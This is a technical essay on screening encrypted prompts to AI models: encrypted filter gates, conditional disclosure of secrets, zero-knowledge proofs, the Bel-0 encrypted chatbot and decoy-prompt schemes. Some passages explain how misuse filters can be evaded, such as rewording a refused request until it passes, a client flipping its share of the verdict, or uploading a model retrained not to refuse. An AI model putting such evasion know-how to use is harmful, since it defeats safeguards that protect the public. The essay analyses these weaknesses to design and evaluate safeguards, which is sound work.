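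A client could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular classifier scored its encrypted prompt below the threshold. Such a proof convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a cheat has only a small chance of success. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines the related problem of checking a claim about an AI system's output while keeping the underlying data, such as medical records, confidential. It cites earlier results that limit how short such checks can be when the computation depends on outside resources, even when privacy is not required.

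Suppose the proofs work and the server rejects any request without one. A user whose prompt fails the classifier can send it anyway, which reveals the verdict to the server, or give up, which reveals nothing but leaves the user without an answer. Among requests with a valid proof, the server still can't tell harmless prompts from harmful ones that the classifier missed.

The argument limits what the server can learn, but it does not rule out refusals, because a refusal only has to change what the user receives. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), for example, proposes using homomorphic encryption to guard encrypted language models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). A refusal hidden from the server can still leak afterwards. If the user's software automatically retries after a refusal, the server sees two requests in quick succession and can guess why.

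### Privacy except for the verdict

A protocol can also reveal one fact on purpose. Let C be a filter that returns 1 for prompts it judges harmful and 0 for the rest. A protocol offers privacy except for the verdict if, for any two prompts p and q with C(p) = C(q), the server's views have the same distribution or distributions that no feasible calculation can tell apart. Secure two-party computation can achieve this because it lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs while each learns only its agreed output, which for the server would be the verdict. Such a protocol passes Lindell's test if someone who knew only a party's own input and output could produce a convincing fake of everything that party saw.

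The server can now flag exactly as well as the filter does. With the classifier from the first worked example, about 9% of its flags would be right. But all flagged prompts still look alike to the server, so no reviewer can pick out the 9%. A provider that wants to recheck the flags has to do so inside the hidden computation, with a stronger classifier that runs before the protocol releases a verdict.

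Protocols for encrypted messaging often reveal more than this. *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, defines "partial client privacy" as confidentiality for every message outside a class C. Messages inside C may lose all confidentiality. Reviewers can then correct the filter's false positives, but each one exposes an innocent person's message. With a million harmless prompts and a 0.05% false-positive rate, a provider could read 500 of them. If it received only verdicts, it could read none of them, but it also could not clear the 500 false flags by itself.

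OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a commercial system, Private Safety Processing, that makes a similar choice. Software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, except that they review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. The system is weaker than the cryptographic version because it withholds content from OpenAI's staff but not from its software. Its verdict is also longer than one bit. For example, ten categories with four levels of severity would make 41 possible verdicts including "no alert", or a little over five bits.

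### Who chooses the filter

How much privacy a user keeps when the provider learns "only the verdict" depends on the filter C, which can be any function of the prompt. A provider could run a filter for nerve agents, or one that returns 1 if the prompt mentions a trade union, a planned merger or a particular journalist. If the provider supplies the filter as its own private input, a proof of security guarantees that the provider learns nothing except C(p), but does not limit which filter the provider chooses. Lindell points out that a malicious party can always replace its input, so a provider that promised to use the nerve-agent filter could submit the journalist filter without breaking the protocol.

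Scheffler and Mayer warn that an arbitrary or corrupted filter C could in effect leave the whole channel unencrypted. In their setting, a filter that flags everything is enough to do this, because the moderator may read whatever is flagged. If the server sees only a one-bit verdict, such a filter reveals nothing, because the verdict is always yes, but a series of well-chosen filters can still reveal the prompt. A filter that returns 1 for half of the plausible prompts halves the possibilities, and 20 such filters applied to the same prompt can single it out from a million candidates. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but 313 one-bit verdicts are enough to identify any one of them.

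Users could demand a filter that rarely flags prompts. If it flags one prompt in 1,000, a negative verdict reveals almost nothing, and the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits of information. This requirement would rule out questions that split the possibilities in half, but it would still allow the journalist filter, which also flags very few prompts. For the few people that filter does flag, the verdict may reveal the only thing the provider wanted to know.

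Publishing the filter would let outsiders examine it, but it would also let people planning misuse test prompts against it in private until one passed. Providers so have a legitimate reason to keep filters secret, but Scheffler and Mayer note that this secrecy prevents users from easily checking what a system detects. Attestation can show which filter the server is running, but not whether what the filter checks for is fair.

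Another safeguard is to record what leaves the protected system. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a rule called "Confine or Declare" for AI services that run in sealed hardware. Data derived from a user stays inside by default, and the service may send it out only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a form the user can inspect. Applied to screening, this would expose a provider that took a copy of the prompt along with the verdict. It would be less effective against a badly chosen filter, because a 1 from the journalist filter is identical to a 1 from the nerve-agent filter, and the stated reason may be false. People planning misuse would also see from the record that the provider had flagged them.

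### How verdicts add up

Even an honest provider learns more with every verdict. Chat software commonly resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a server that screens every request judges the opening message again each time. If the provider also changes the filter between messages, a 30-message conversation can yield 30 different verdicts on the first message, enough to identify it among a billion candidates. A fixed filter prevents this, but providers have good reasons to update their filters.

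Adding noise to the verdicts doesn't solve the problem. If the protocol reports the true verdict 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise (ε = 1), even a perfect filter would give the provider about 270,000 false flags per million requests, so a single verdict would be useless for screening. But if the server could obtain 11 verdicts on the same prompt, each with fresh noise, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Sarwate and colleagues give the general rule that k disclosures about the same data, each with privacy level ε, have a combined level of at most kε. Toledo and colleagues accordingly advise users of leaky retrieval schemes to limit repeated or related queries.

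The provider can also combine verdicts on different prompts if it can tie them to one account. If errors were independent and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have only about a 0.4% chance of five or more false flags, so five flags would look like good evidence of misuse. But errors are rarely independent, because people tend to ask about the same things repeatedly. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day might collect five false flags in a week, and the provider could then make a fair guess at her profession without reading any of her prompts.

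## Refusing a request without learning what it was

In the late 1990s, cryptographers worked out how a database operator could refuse a request without being able to read it. The same idea works for a language model that computes on encrypted text, but the provider loses nearly all the information it normally gets from a refusal.

### Masking a forbidden record

In conditional disclosure of secrets, servers release a secret to a client only if the client's hidden query meets a rule. *Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) introduced the technique to limit what people could extract from a database through private information retrieval. Its example is a company that sells stock information and charges by the amount retrieved. The company has to keep customers from getting more than they paid for, without seeing what they asked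 for.

A small addition lets the two-server protocol with eight records refuse record 5. The client's two sets differ only in the record it wants. If it wants record 5, exactly one of the sets contains record 5, and if it wants any other record, either both sets contain record 5 or neither does. Neither server can tell which case applies, because each receives only one set.

Before each query, the servers agree on four random bits that the client doesn't know: u, v, r₀ and r₁. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, they then do the following:

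1. The first server masks its answer with u and the second masks its answer with v. The client needs s = u ⊕ v to remove the masks.
2. The first server also sends s ⊕ r₁ if its set contains record 5, and s ⊕ r₀ if it doesn't.
3. The second server also sends r₁ if its set contains record 5, and r₀ if it doesn't.

If the sets agree about record 5, both messages contain the same r, and the client cancels it to get s. If the sets disagree, the client has s masked by one random bit, plus a different random bit that doesn't help remove the mask.

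Suppose u = 0, v = 1, r₀ = 1 and r₁ = 0, so that s = 1, and the records again hold 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A client who wants record 2 sends {1, 2, 4, 7} and {1, 4, 7}. The masked answers are 1 and 1, and the extra messages are 0 and 1, so the exclusive-or of all four is 1, the value of record 2. A client who wants record 5 sends {1, 4, 5, 7} and {1, 4, 7}, and receives 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their exclusive-or is 0, but record 5 holds a 1. With other random bits the result would have been 1, so the client does no better than tossing a coin.

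A client cannot retrieve record 5 by altering its software. It can remove the masks only if the two sets it sends both include record 5 or both omit it, and in either case record 5 does not affect the result. A dishonest client could still obtain the exclusive-or of several permitted records, which Gertner and colleagues prevent by also making disclosure depend on whether the query is well formed. To ban more records, the servers split s into random parts and release each part under its own condition, which adds two bits of communication per banned record.

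In *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets*, Applebaum, Arkis and colleagues define the guarantee to allow for small errors. If the rule holds, the client almost always recovers the secret. If it fails, someone who knew only the query could produce fake server messages whose distribution is within a small statistical distance of the real one. In the eight-record example, both errors are zero.

The servers need a source of shared random numbers that the client can't see. Gertner and colleagues proved that without one, servers that don't communicate with each other cannot protect the data against a client with unlimited computing power. If it is enough to protect against clients with limited computing power, the servers can generate the numbers from a short shared seed.

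### Rules about who may ask

An operator that knows which account is asking can apply different rules to different accounts. For a vetted virologist, the servers would skip the check on record 5 and send s. This allows exceptions that plain private information retrieval cannot make, and the servers still don't learn whether the virologist ever fetched record 5.

Some users may want to hide their qualifications as well. *Oblivious Transfer with Access Control* (Camenisch, Dubovitskaya and Neven, 2009) describes a protocol for this based on oblivious transfer, which limits each hidden query to one record. An issuer gives each user a credential, such as a signed statement that she is a physician. The operator encrypts every record under a key that depends on the record's access rule. To open a record, the user proves in zero knowledge that her credentials satisfy the rule, and the operator helps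 her decrypt the record without learning which record it is or which credentials she holds.

In *Controlling Access to an Oblivious Database Using Stateful Anonymous Credentials* (2009), Coull, Green and Hohenberger make access depend on what a user has already fetched. The user's credential records her position in a graph of permitted moves, and she exchanges the credential for an updated one at each access. A consultant who had opened one bank's files could then lose access to a rival bank's files, without the operator learning that she had opened either.

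The rule for refusing a request can also be based on price. *Priced Oblivious Transfer* (Aiello, Ishai and Reingold, 2001) describes a buyer who deposits money with a seller of digital goods and then buys items one at a time. A buyer who can't afford an item receives nothing usable. The seller learns the size of the deposit and the number of transactions, but not which items the buyer chose, what they cost, or when the money ran out. The paper also adapts conditional disclosure to a single server.

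All of these rules require someone to have labelled the records beforehand. For a language model, the rule has to be a calculation on the prompt itself.

### Two ways to compute on a hidden prompt

With fully homomorphic encryption, a server can turn encryptions of x and y into encryptions of x + y and x × y without the key. Programs can be built from additions and multiplications, so the server can in principle run any program on encrypted data. A language model's matrix arithmetic already uses only these two operations. Its activation functions, which transform numbers between layers, use others, so engineers replace them with polynomials that give nearly the same results. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) studied how such replacements affect the accuracy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They also ran its encrypted computation on a graphics card, over 200 times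 faster than on an ordinary processor.

Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted data. The server has to refresh the data before the noise makes the message unrecoverable, using a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping. Running a large model requires bootstrapping many times per token.

Secure multi-party computation divides the work between the client and the server. The client splits each number in its prompt into two random parts that add up to the original, keeps one part and sends the other to the server. Each side can add its own parts alone, but the two have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers.

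This active role lets the client tamper with screening. Suppose a filter's verdict is 1, for harmful, and the client and server each hold one of two bits whose exclusive-or is the verdict. If the client flips its bit, the verdict becomes 0 and the protocol delivers the answer. Protocols designed for an honest-but-curious client don't prevent this. Stronger protocols attach an authentication code to each bit so that the server can detect the change, but they require more computation. With homomorphic encryption, the client sends its encrypted prompt and waits for a reply, so it has no part of the verdict to alter.

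### The encrypted gate

Suppose that a server runs both a language model and a misuse filter on the same encrypted prompt. The filter's verdict b is 1 if it judges the prompt harmful and 0 otherwise, and it comes out encrypted. The server then computes

(1 − b) × answer + b × refusal

on the encrypted values and returns the result.

Models represent each token as a number. Suppose the answer's next token is 417 and the refusal's is 12. If the verdict b is 0, the client decrypts 1 × 417 + 0 × 12 = 417. If b is 1, it decrypts 0 × 417 + 1 × 12 = 12. The server performs the same operations in both cases and sees only encrypted numbers, so it learns nothing about the verdict.

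The filter and the model work on the same encrypted text, so a dishonest client can't send the filter a harmless prompt and the model a harmful one. This makes the filter much harder to fool than a classifier on the user's laptop, whose "harmless" label anyone could forge. The provider also keeps the filter on its own servers, where outsiders can't examine it.

The verdict b must be exactly 0 or 1, but filters usually produce a score, and some encryption schemes can only approximate the comparison of that score with a threshold. If b came out as 0.98, the client would decrypt 0.02 × 417 + 0.98 × 12 = 20.1, which still depends on 417, the token the gate should hide. The server therefore has to round the verdict while it is encrypted and add enough random noise to the result to cover any remaining trace of the answer.

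If the scheme computes exactly, modulo a prime, the server could use a form of conditional disclosure instead. It would pick a fresh random number R for each token and return answer + b × R. A client whose prompt passed (b = 0) would read the answer, and any other client would get a random number.

The gate saves no computation on refused requests. The server can't tell which requests those are, so it computes the whole harmful answer and then multiplies it by an encrypted zero. It also can't reserve a stronger classifier for suspicious traffic. If it can't read a probe's result, it has to run that classifier on every request, which would cancel most of the computation saved by Anthropic's newer design. Sending suspicious questions to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, would require running both models on every request.

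Simple filters already run under encryption. Google used its HEIR compiler to convert a credit-card fraud detector and a network intrusion detector into programs that work on encrypted data, and measured their speed on a single processor thread. A filter has to be much larger to tell a student's question about a virus culture from an attacker's.

Low precision matters less here than for flags. With the classifier from the first worked example, the gate would wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests per million. The users who sent them would be annoyed, but none would face a ban or have a reviewer read their prompts.

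### Getting a verdict back from the client

A provider might want to know that a prompt was flagged, as well as refuse it. De Castro and colleagues note that with homomorphic encryption, only the client that holds the secret key can learn the result. The server would have to ask the client for the result, and a dishonest client would always report 0.

The server can prevent a client from falsely reporting that its prompt passed, using the same arithmetic as the gate. It picks two long random numbers, k₀ and k₁, and computes (1 − b) × k₀ + b × k₁ on the encrypted verdict b, which is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. It then asks the client to decrypt the result and send it back. A client whose prompt failed sees only k₁, so it can't report k₀. It can decline to reply, but honest users also fail to reply when their connections drop, so the provider can't assume that every missing reply means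 a failed prompt.

This extra step lets the provider learn the verdict, though nothing else, so users again depend on the provider's choice of filter. The gate is safer for users without this step because no filter, however intrusive, can then send the provider any information.

### Refusals trained into the model

Even without a filter, a model running on encrypted prompts can refuse harmful requests if its developer trained it to. The training changes the model's weights, and the server uses the same weights whether or not the prompt is encrypted.

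A working example is Bel-0, a chatbot that runs entirely on encrypted data, which the Belgian company Belfort released on November 30, 2026. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, calls it the first large language model to do so. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that anyone can download. Meta trained the Instruct version to decline harmful requests.

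*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses the model's original weights. In a test on 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different next token from the unencrypted model about 85 times (0.028%). Trained refusals should therefore be almost unchanged. The test did not measure refusals, though, and a different word at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. If the differences are spread evenly, only about 0.3% of replies have one in their first ten tokens.

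Refusals matter little for Bel-0, because someone who wants harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing. They would matter much more for an encrypted service running a model whose weights are secret, such as Claude or GPT-6, because that service could give people capabilities they couldn't get any other way.

A provider can also rely on trained refusals only if it controls the weights. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, AloePri, in which the client prepares the weights. The client secretly shuffles the model's vocabulary, so that each token number stands for a different token, then adjusts the weights to match and disguises them with noise and matrix transformations. It uploads the disguised model to the provider's servers and sends prompts in the shuffled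 vocabulary. A 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran about as fast with this method as without protection, with an accuracy loss of at most 3.5%. But a client could upload a version retrained not to refuse, and the provider would have trouble telling. The method also protects privacy less well than encryption, since the best attacks still recovered up to 5% of the tokens.

### What encrypted inference costs

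Until recently, cryptographic methods were far too slow for conversation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues cite BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing and takes about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. Faisal reports that Sylph, the best academic prototype, takes about 12 seconds per token.

Bel-0 takes about 0.6 seconds per token on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, after an initial wait of almost five seconds, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The same model without encryption is roughly 70 times faster. A safety filter that added 23.7% to the computation, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, would make the user wait about 15 seconds longer. If the filter had to judge the complete answer first, the user would see nothing until it finished.

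Belfort's *Current limitations* estimates that a B200 chip shared by several users could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar. Faisal compares this with 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the unencrypted model, which is 2,000 times as many. The preview is more expensive still because its eight chips serve one person at a time. Assuming each chip rents for $5 an hour, they produce about 150 tokens per dollar.

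These costs make Bel-0 best suited to work that can run overnight, such as sorting documents or extracting fields from them. Belfort plans a 27-billion-parameter model for 2027. By 2029, it aims to make encrypted models cheaper than running a model in-house.

### What Bel-0 leaves exposed

In the preview, all users share one secret key. Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can decrypt it. De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key to read an answer describes the planned product. The preview uses a shared key because the server needs a separate set of "evaluation keys", about 45 gigabytes, for each secret key, and sharing means storing only one set. Testers have already used the system with their own keys.

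On its chatbot's front page, Belfort invites people to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud", then warns them not to submit real sensitive data. The warning is justified, because while the shared key is in use, Belfort could decrypt prompts and screen them as any other provider can.

With individual keys, the server would still see when a request arrived, how large it was and the network address it came from. Belfort also points out that users have to trust their own client software, which handles the prompt before encryption and holds the key. Neither the announcement nor the list of limitations mentions misuse.

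Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens and keeps no history, so each question starts a new conversation. To continue a conversation, the client would have to send the encrypted history with every request. This would be slower, but it would let an encrypted filter screen the whole conversation, which helps catch misuse spread across requests that look harmless individually.

Belfort also acknowledges that users get no proof of what the server computed. The server could run a different model and return its output in valid encrypted form. Similarly, a provider that announced a filter for weapons questions could also refuse questions about a political scandal. Users would see the refusals and could compare them, but they couldn't inspect the filter.

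### Proving that a hidden prompt is allowed

A server could also require each user to prove that a prompt is allowed before processing it. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for ordinary network traffic in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*. A middlebox is a machine that filters network traffic, for example to block certain websites at a school. It can't read which site a user is looking up if the lookup is encrypted. In their system, the user's device encrypts the lookup and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the site isn't on the blocked list. The middlebox lets the request through only if the proof is valid.

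For website lookups, the middlebox checked each proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the user's device took several seconds to create one. Depending on the type of proof, the device might also have to store hundreds of megabytes.

Checking a name against a list takes far less computation than running a neural classifier. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports speeds for two systems that prove a language model has done its computation correctly. The first takes 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. At that rate, a user would need more than five hours to prove the verdict of a classifier of that size on a 128-token prompt. A classifier a thousandth of the size would take about 19 seconds, if proving time is proportional to size. The second system, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so it would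 need less than three seconds for the same prompt. However, it runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that few users have at home.

The user's device also needs a copy of the classifier to create the proof, so the provider can't keep the filter secret. The encrypted gate avoids this problem and needs no proof, because a prompt that fails the filter gets no useful answer. Applebaum and colleagues similarly list conditional disclosure as a lightweight alternative to zero-knowledge proofs in some settings.

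### Trying again without leaving a record

People can still test the encrypted gate by sending prompts and seeing which ones are refused, and the provider doesn't learn that anyone was refused.

Suppose a filter catches 94.8% of harmful prompts, as OpenAI's monitor did in its biology test, and each rewording of a request independently has a 5.2% chance of getting through. A person who tries 50 rewordings has a 93% chance of at least one success. If the provider could see its flags and closed the account at the third one, the chance would be about 15%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that recognises one wording will probably recognise similar ones, so 93% is too high. The comparison still shows that much of a filter's strength comes from the provider's ability to stop people who keep trying.

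A provider can count requests without reading them, so it could limit each account to, say, 20 a day. This would slow down persistent attackers, but it would slow down a law firm with 500 contracts to summarise just as much.

The server could block accounts that keep failing by storing an encrypted count of each account's refusals, much as the server in priced oblivious transfer holds a balance that it cannot read. It would add the encrypted verdict b to the account's counter after every request, and the gate would refuse everything once the counter reached three. The attacker's chance would fall back to about 15% per account, and the provider would never learn that it had locked anyone out.

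Harmless users would sometimes lock themselves out, though. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, about 8% of people who sent 1,000 harmless requests would reach three refusals. The provider couldn't tell that this had happened or why, so users would have to report it. Resetting the counter each month would help but would also give attackers a fresh set of attempts.

### When the filter stops working

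If a faulty update made the filter approve everything or refuse half of all harmless requests, the provider would see no change on its servers. A provider that reads its filter's flags would notice either fault quickly, because the number of flags would drop or rise sharply.

The provider can catch such faults by encrypting test prompts with its own key, sending them through the gate and decrypting the replies. It can repeat this after every update and mix the tests in with live traffic. But the tests contain only prompts that somebody at the company has thought of. Anthropic discovered only in live traffic that its nuclear classifier was wrongly flagging news discussions, and behind an encrypted gate it would have had to wait for users to complain.

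Relying on complaints would also tend to make the filter more permissive with each round of corrections, because the provider would hear about false positives but almost never about misses. Users who are wrongly refused have a reason to report it and can attach the prompt, but users who get harmful answers have every reason to keep quiet. Asking users to volunteer their conversations for review wouldn't fix this, because people planning misuse wouldn't volunteer. The provider would have to learn about misses from outside researchers, the police, or victims.

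## How decoy prompts are made and how well they hide the real one

A user can hide a prompt among decoys with existing models and without the provider's cooperation. The provider answers the whole batch, and the user keeps only the answer to the real prompt. Privacy depends entirely on whether the provider can tell which prompt is real.

### One among k

The usual measure of this kind of hiding is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney introduced for publishing tables of personal data such as hospital records. Even with names removed, a combination of postcode, birth date and sex may fit only one person. Researchers call these details quasi-identifiers. *Augmenting Anonymized Data with AI* (2025) defines a table as k-anonymous if each record is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers. With k = 5, someone who knows a neighbour's postcode, birth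 date and sex cannot narrow the search to fewer than five records.

Applied to prompts, k-anonymity means that the provider cannot tell the real prompt apart from at least k − 1 decoys. In the earlier example, the patient's software asks about twelve illnesses, so k = 12. Even with a large k, prompts can reveal a lot, as tables can. If all five matching hospital records list HIV, the neighbour's diagnosis is no longer secret. Similarly, if all twelve questions concern cancers, the provider learns that the patient is probably worried about cancer.

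This guarantee is much weaker than that of private information retrieval, because the server reads every prompt and the scheme hides only which one is real. A batch without a question about diabetes shows that the patient didn't ask about diabetes, so a decoy scheme is generally not ε-private for any finite ε. The exception is a batch that covers every possibility. If the only secret in a prompt is the user's age, the software can send one copy for each age from 18 to 70. Every user in that range then sends the same batch, which is like downloading a whole database to hide which record is wanted.

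Suppose that the provider has some idea, before it sees the batch, of how likely the user is to send each prompt. If the choice of decoys gives nothing away, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular prompt p is real:

(prior probability of p) / (sum of the prior probabilities of all prompts in the batch).

If the patient asked about insulin last month, the provider might consider diabetes 20 times as likely as each of the other eleven illnesses. The chance that the diabetes question is real would then rise from 1/12 to 20/31, or about 65%. Good decoys therefore have to be about as likely as the real prompt, given what the provider already knows.

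### Fake messages and fake searches

In 1998, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, proposed chaffing and winnowing, a way to keep messages confidential without encrypting them. As Li and colleagues explain, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short authentication code for the real message. The sender then mixes in fake messages (the chaff) with invalid codes. The receiver checks each code and discards the fakes, which is the winnowing. An eavesdropper without the key can't check the codes and has to judge the messages by their content.

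The browser extension TrackMeNot applied a similar idea to web searches. Its developers released it in August 2006, after AOL disclosed 650,000 users' search queries, and Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted over 350,000 downloads. It sent fake searches in the background, starting with phrases from news feeds and lists of popular searches. Over time it replaced these with phrases from the results of the user's real searches, so the fake searches moved closer to the user's interests. It also clicked on some results, copied the browser's technical headers, and sometimes sent related searches in quick bursts, as people do.

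GooPIR, a tool from 2009, put the real search terms and fake ones into a single query joined by "OR", then picked out the relevant results on the user's computer. It chose fake words about as common as the real ones. Despite its name, it was not private information retrieval, because the search engine could read all the terms.

In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could separate TrackMeNot's fake searches from real ones. They chose 60 people from the AOL logs and ran a copy of TrackMeNot for each. They trained ordinary classifiers on each person's first two months of searches, then tested them on the third month's searches mixed with fakes. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. At those rates, more than 99% of the searches labelled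 as real would be real, even with ten fakes for every real search.

The classifiers found all of some people's searches but under 10% of other people's. The attack relied on searches the person made before installing TrackMeNot, which a search engine would normally have for an existing user. A new user with no search history would be harder to attack this way.

In *Quantifying Web-Search Privacy* (2014), Gervais, Shokri and colleagues later developed a general method for measuring such attacks, in which the attacker learns to recognise which searches belong together. *Web Privacy*, by Houssiau and colleagues, reports that a review by Balsa and colleagues found flaws that could reveal sensitive information in every search obfuscator it evaluated. Some developers responded that they meant their tools more as a protest against mass data collection than as robust protection. *TrackMeNot* (2011),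 a paper on a redesign of the extension, acknowledges that the first versions offered no strong privacy guarantees.

### Fakes that a language model finds equally likely

TrackMeNot assembled its fakes from news feeds and search results, with no check on whether the user might plausibly have typed them. Language models make such a check possible, because they assign a probability to any piece of text. Li and colleagues use this in a method called Prompt Obfuscation:

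1. Software tags the sensitive parts of the prompt, such as names, dates and medical conditions. Li and colleagues used Google's detector of personal information, but users could supply a small model of their own.
2. For each tagged phrase, the software blanks out the phrase and asks a language model how likely the original words are in that gap. It then searches for other phrases that are almost equally likely there.
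3. The software puts these phrases into copies of the prompt to make λ fakes. A secret key, which the user shares with the software, determines the real prompt's position among the λ + 1.
4. The provider's model answers all λ + 1 prompts in parallel, and the user keeps the answer at the secret position.

For the name "Mrs. Loraine Wicks" in a set of clinical notes, the method produced "Mrs. Lillian Brown", "Mrs. Lydia Jackson" and many others.

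A parameter ε sets how close the match must be. The natural logarithms of the two phrases' probabilities may differ by at most ε, so with ε = 0.1 a fake is at most about 10% more or less likely than the original. The search builds each fake one token at a time. It divides the range of probabilities into narrow bands and keeps only tokens in the same band as the original token at that position. For a four-token phrase with ε = 0.1, each band is 0.025 wide on the logarithmic scale.

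Because the bands are the same for every phrase, the full search would return the same set whichever member it started from, so the set doesn't reveal the original. But the algorithm keeps only a limited number of top candidates, so searches from different members can return different sets. If the real phrase isn't among the top candidates, an attacker who reruns the search from each prompt in the batch can identify it. Choosing fakes at random from the full set would avoid this problem.

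### The chance of a correct guess

Li and colleagues calculate how often an attacker who sees all λ + 1 prompts would guess the real one. The attacker in this calculation knows exactly how likely people are to write each prompt. The model that chose the fakes only estimates this, and δ measures its error: its estimates are wrong by a factor of at most e^δ in either direction. The chance of a correct guess then lies between

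1 / (1 + λe^(ε+2δ)) and 1 / (1 + λe^(−ε−2δ)).

The error δ counts twice because the model may overestimate the real prompt and underestimate the fakes, or the reverse. With seven fakes, ε = 0.1 and a perfect model (δ = 0), the attacker's chance of picking the real prompt is between 1/(1 + 7 × 1.105) = 11.4% and 1/(1 + 7 × 0.905) = 13.6%. Guessing at random among eight prompts succeeds 12.5% of the time, so the attacker gains at most about 1.1 percentage points.

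The result depends much more on δ than on ε. These are the upper limits with ε = 0.1:

| Largest error in the model's estimates | 7 fakes | 52 fakes | 360 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 13.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| A factor of 1.6 (δ = 0.5) | 30% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| A factor of 2.7 (δ = 1) | 54% | 14% | 2.2% |
| A factor of 7.4 (δ = 2) | 90% | 54% | 14% |

Users can choose ε and λ, but they can't find out δ, because nobody knows the true probability of a prompt. Li and colleagues expect δ to be close to zero for simple gaps such as "I am [AGE] years old", which have few possible answers, all of which appear many times in the model's training data.

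Prompts with several sensitive phrases are harder to protect, because the phrases' ε values add up. The clinical notes in Li and colleagues' test averaged 13 such phrases. If each phrase has ε = 0.1, the total is 1.3, and the upper limit with seven fakes rises from 13.6% to 34%, even with a perfect model. The method also assumes that the phrases are independent. A fake age of nine and a fake diagnosis of prostate cancer may each fit the rest of the note, but together they make the fake easy to rule out.

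### How many fakes there are

Li and colleagues used Llama 3 to count the fakes available for details in the clinical notes and in a set of résumés. At ε = 0.1, they found about 360 for a date, which is close to the number of days in a year, and 52 for an age, which covers nearly every age from 18 to 70. The software could therefore send almost every possible value for these details.

The count depends on the model used. For place names, Llama 2 found 2.4 times as many alternatives as the newer Llama 3. Llama 3 concentrates its probability on fewer next words, so fewer alternatives are rated equally likely. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities, also increases the count. But neither using an older model nor raising the temperature makes the extra fakes more convincing to a provider with a better model, and doing either may only increase δ.

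This experiment measured how many fakes are as likely as the original under Llama 3, but not how often an attacker could pick out the real prompt.

The fakes added a modest delay. With eight users sharing a graphics card, seven fakes per prompt slowed generation by about 8% on average, and fifteen slowed it by 15 to 20%. Finding up to 512 fakes for an eight-token phrase delayed the start of the answer by about a second. Generation slowed so little because the card had spare capacity, but Li and colleagues found that the delay grows faster with larger numbers of fakes.

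### What the decoys add to sealed hardware

Li and colleagues designed Prompt Obfuscation as a second layer of protection. In their full system, sealed hardware normally keeps all λ + 1 prompts away from the process that runs the provider's model, so an attacker would first have to reconstruct them. With good fakes, the number of prompts reconstructed hardly affects the attacker's chance of identifying the real one. Someone who recovers four of eight prompts has a 50% chance of having the real one among them and, if it is there, at most a 27% chance of picking it, so the overall chance is at most 13.5%. The hardware makes more difference when the fakes are poor. With δ = 1, the upper limit is 54% for an attacker who recovers all eight prompts but 37% for one who recovers four.

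The model process still has access to the answers in plain text. An answer about managing diabetes reveals much of the question, so the decoys matter even if the hardware works perfectly. With them, the provider sees eight answers about eight illnesses and doesn't know which one the user will read. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier version of the system for exposing answers and presents an alternative that keeps both prompts and answers inside the sealed hardware.

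### Decoys for an ordinary chatbot

*ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make decoys for commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude without any changes by the provider. Each fake keeps the structure of the real question but replaces its private details. For example, a question about the responsibilities of software engineers might become one about school teachers. Two parameters set how much the replacement must differ in meaning from the original and how fluently the fake must read. A third, μ, limits the share of prompts in the batch that may contain the real detail, so with μ = 1/10 it appears in at most one prompt in ten.

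The number of prompts needed grows quickly with the number of private details in a question. Suppose a pregnant woman in Leeds asks about treatment for diabetes and wants to hide her illness, city and pregnancy. Ten prompts, each with a different illness, city and circumstance, would not be enough, because a provider that knows she lives in Leeds could discard the nine that name other cities. To prevent this, her software has to combine every illness with every city and every circumstance, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 prompts. In general, m private details require (1/μ)^m prompts.

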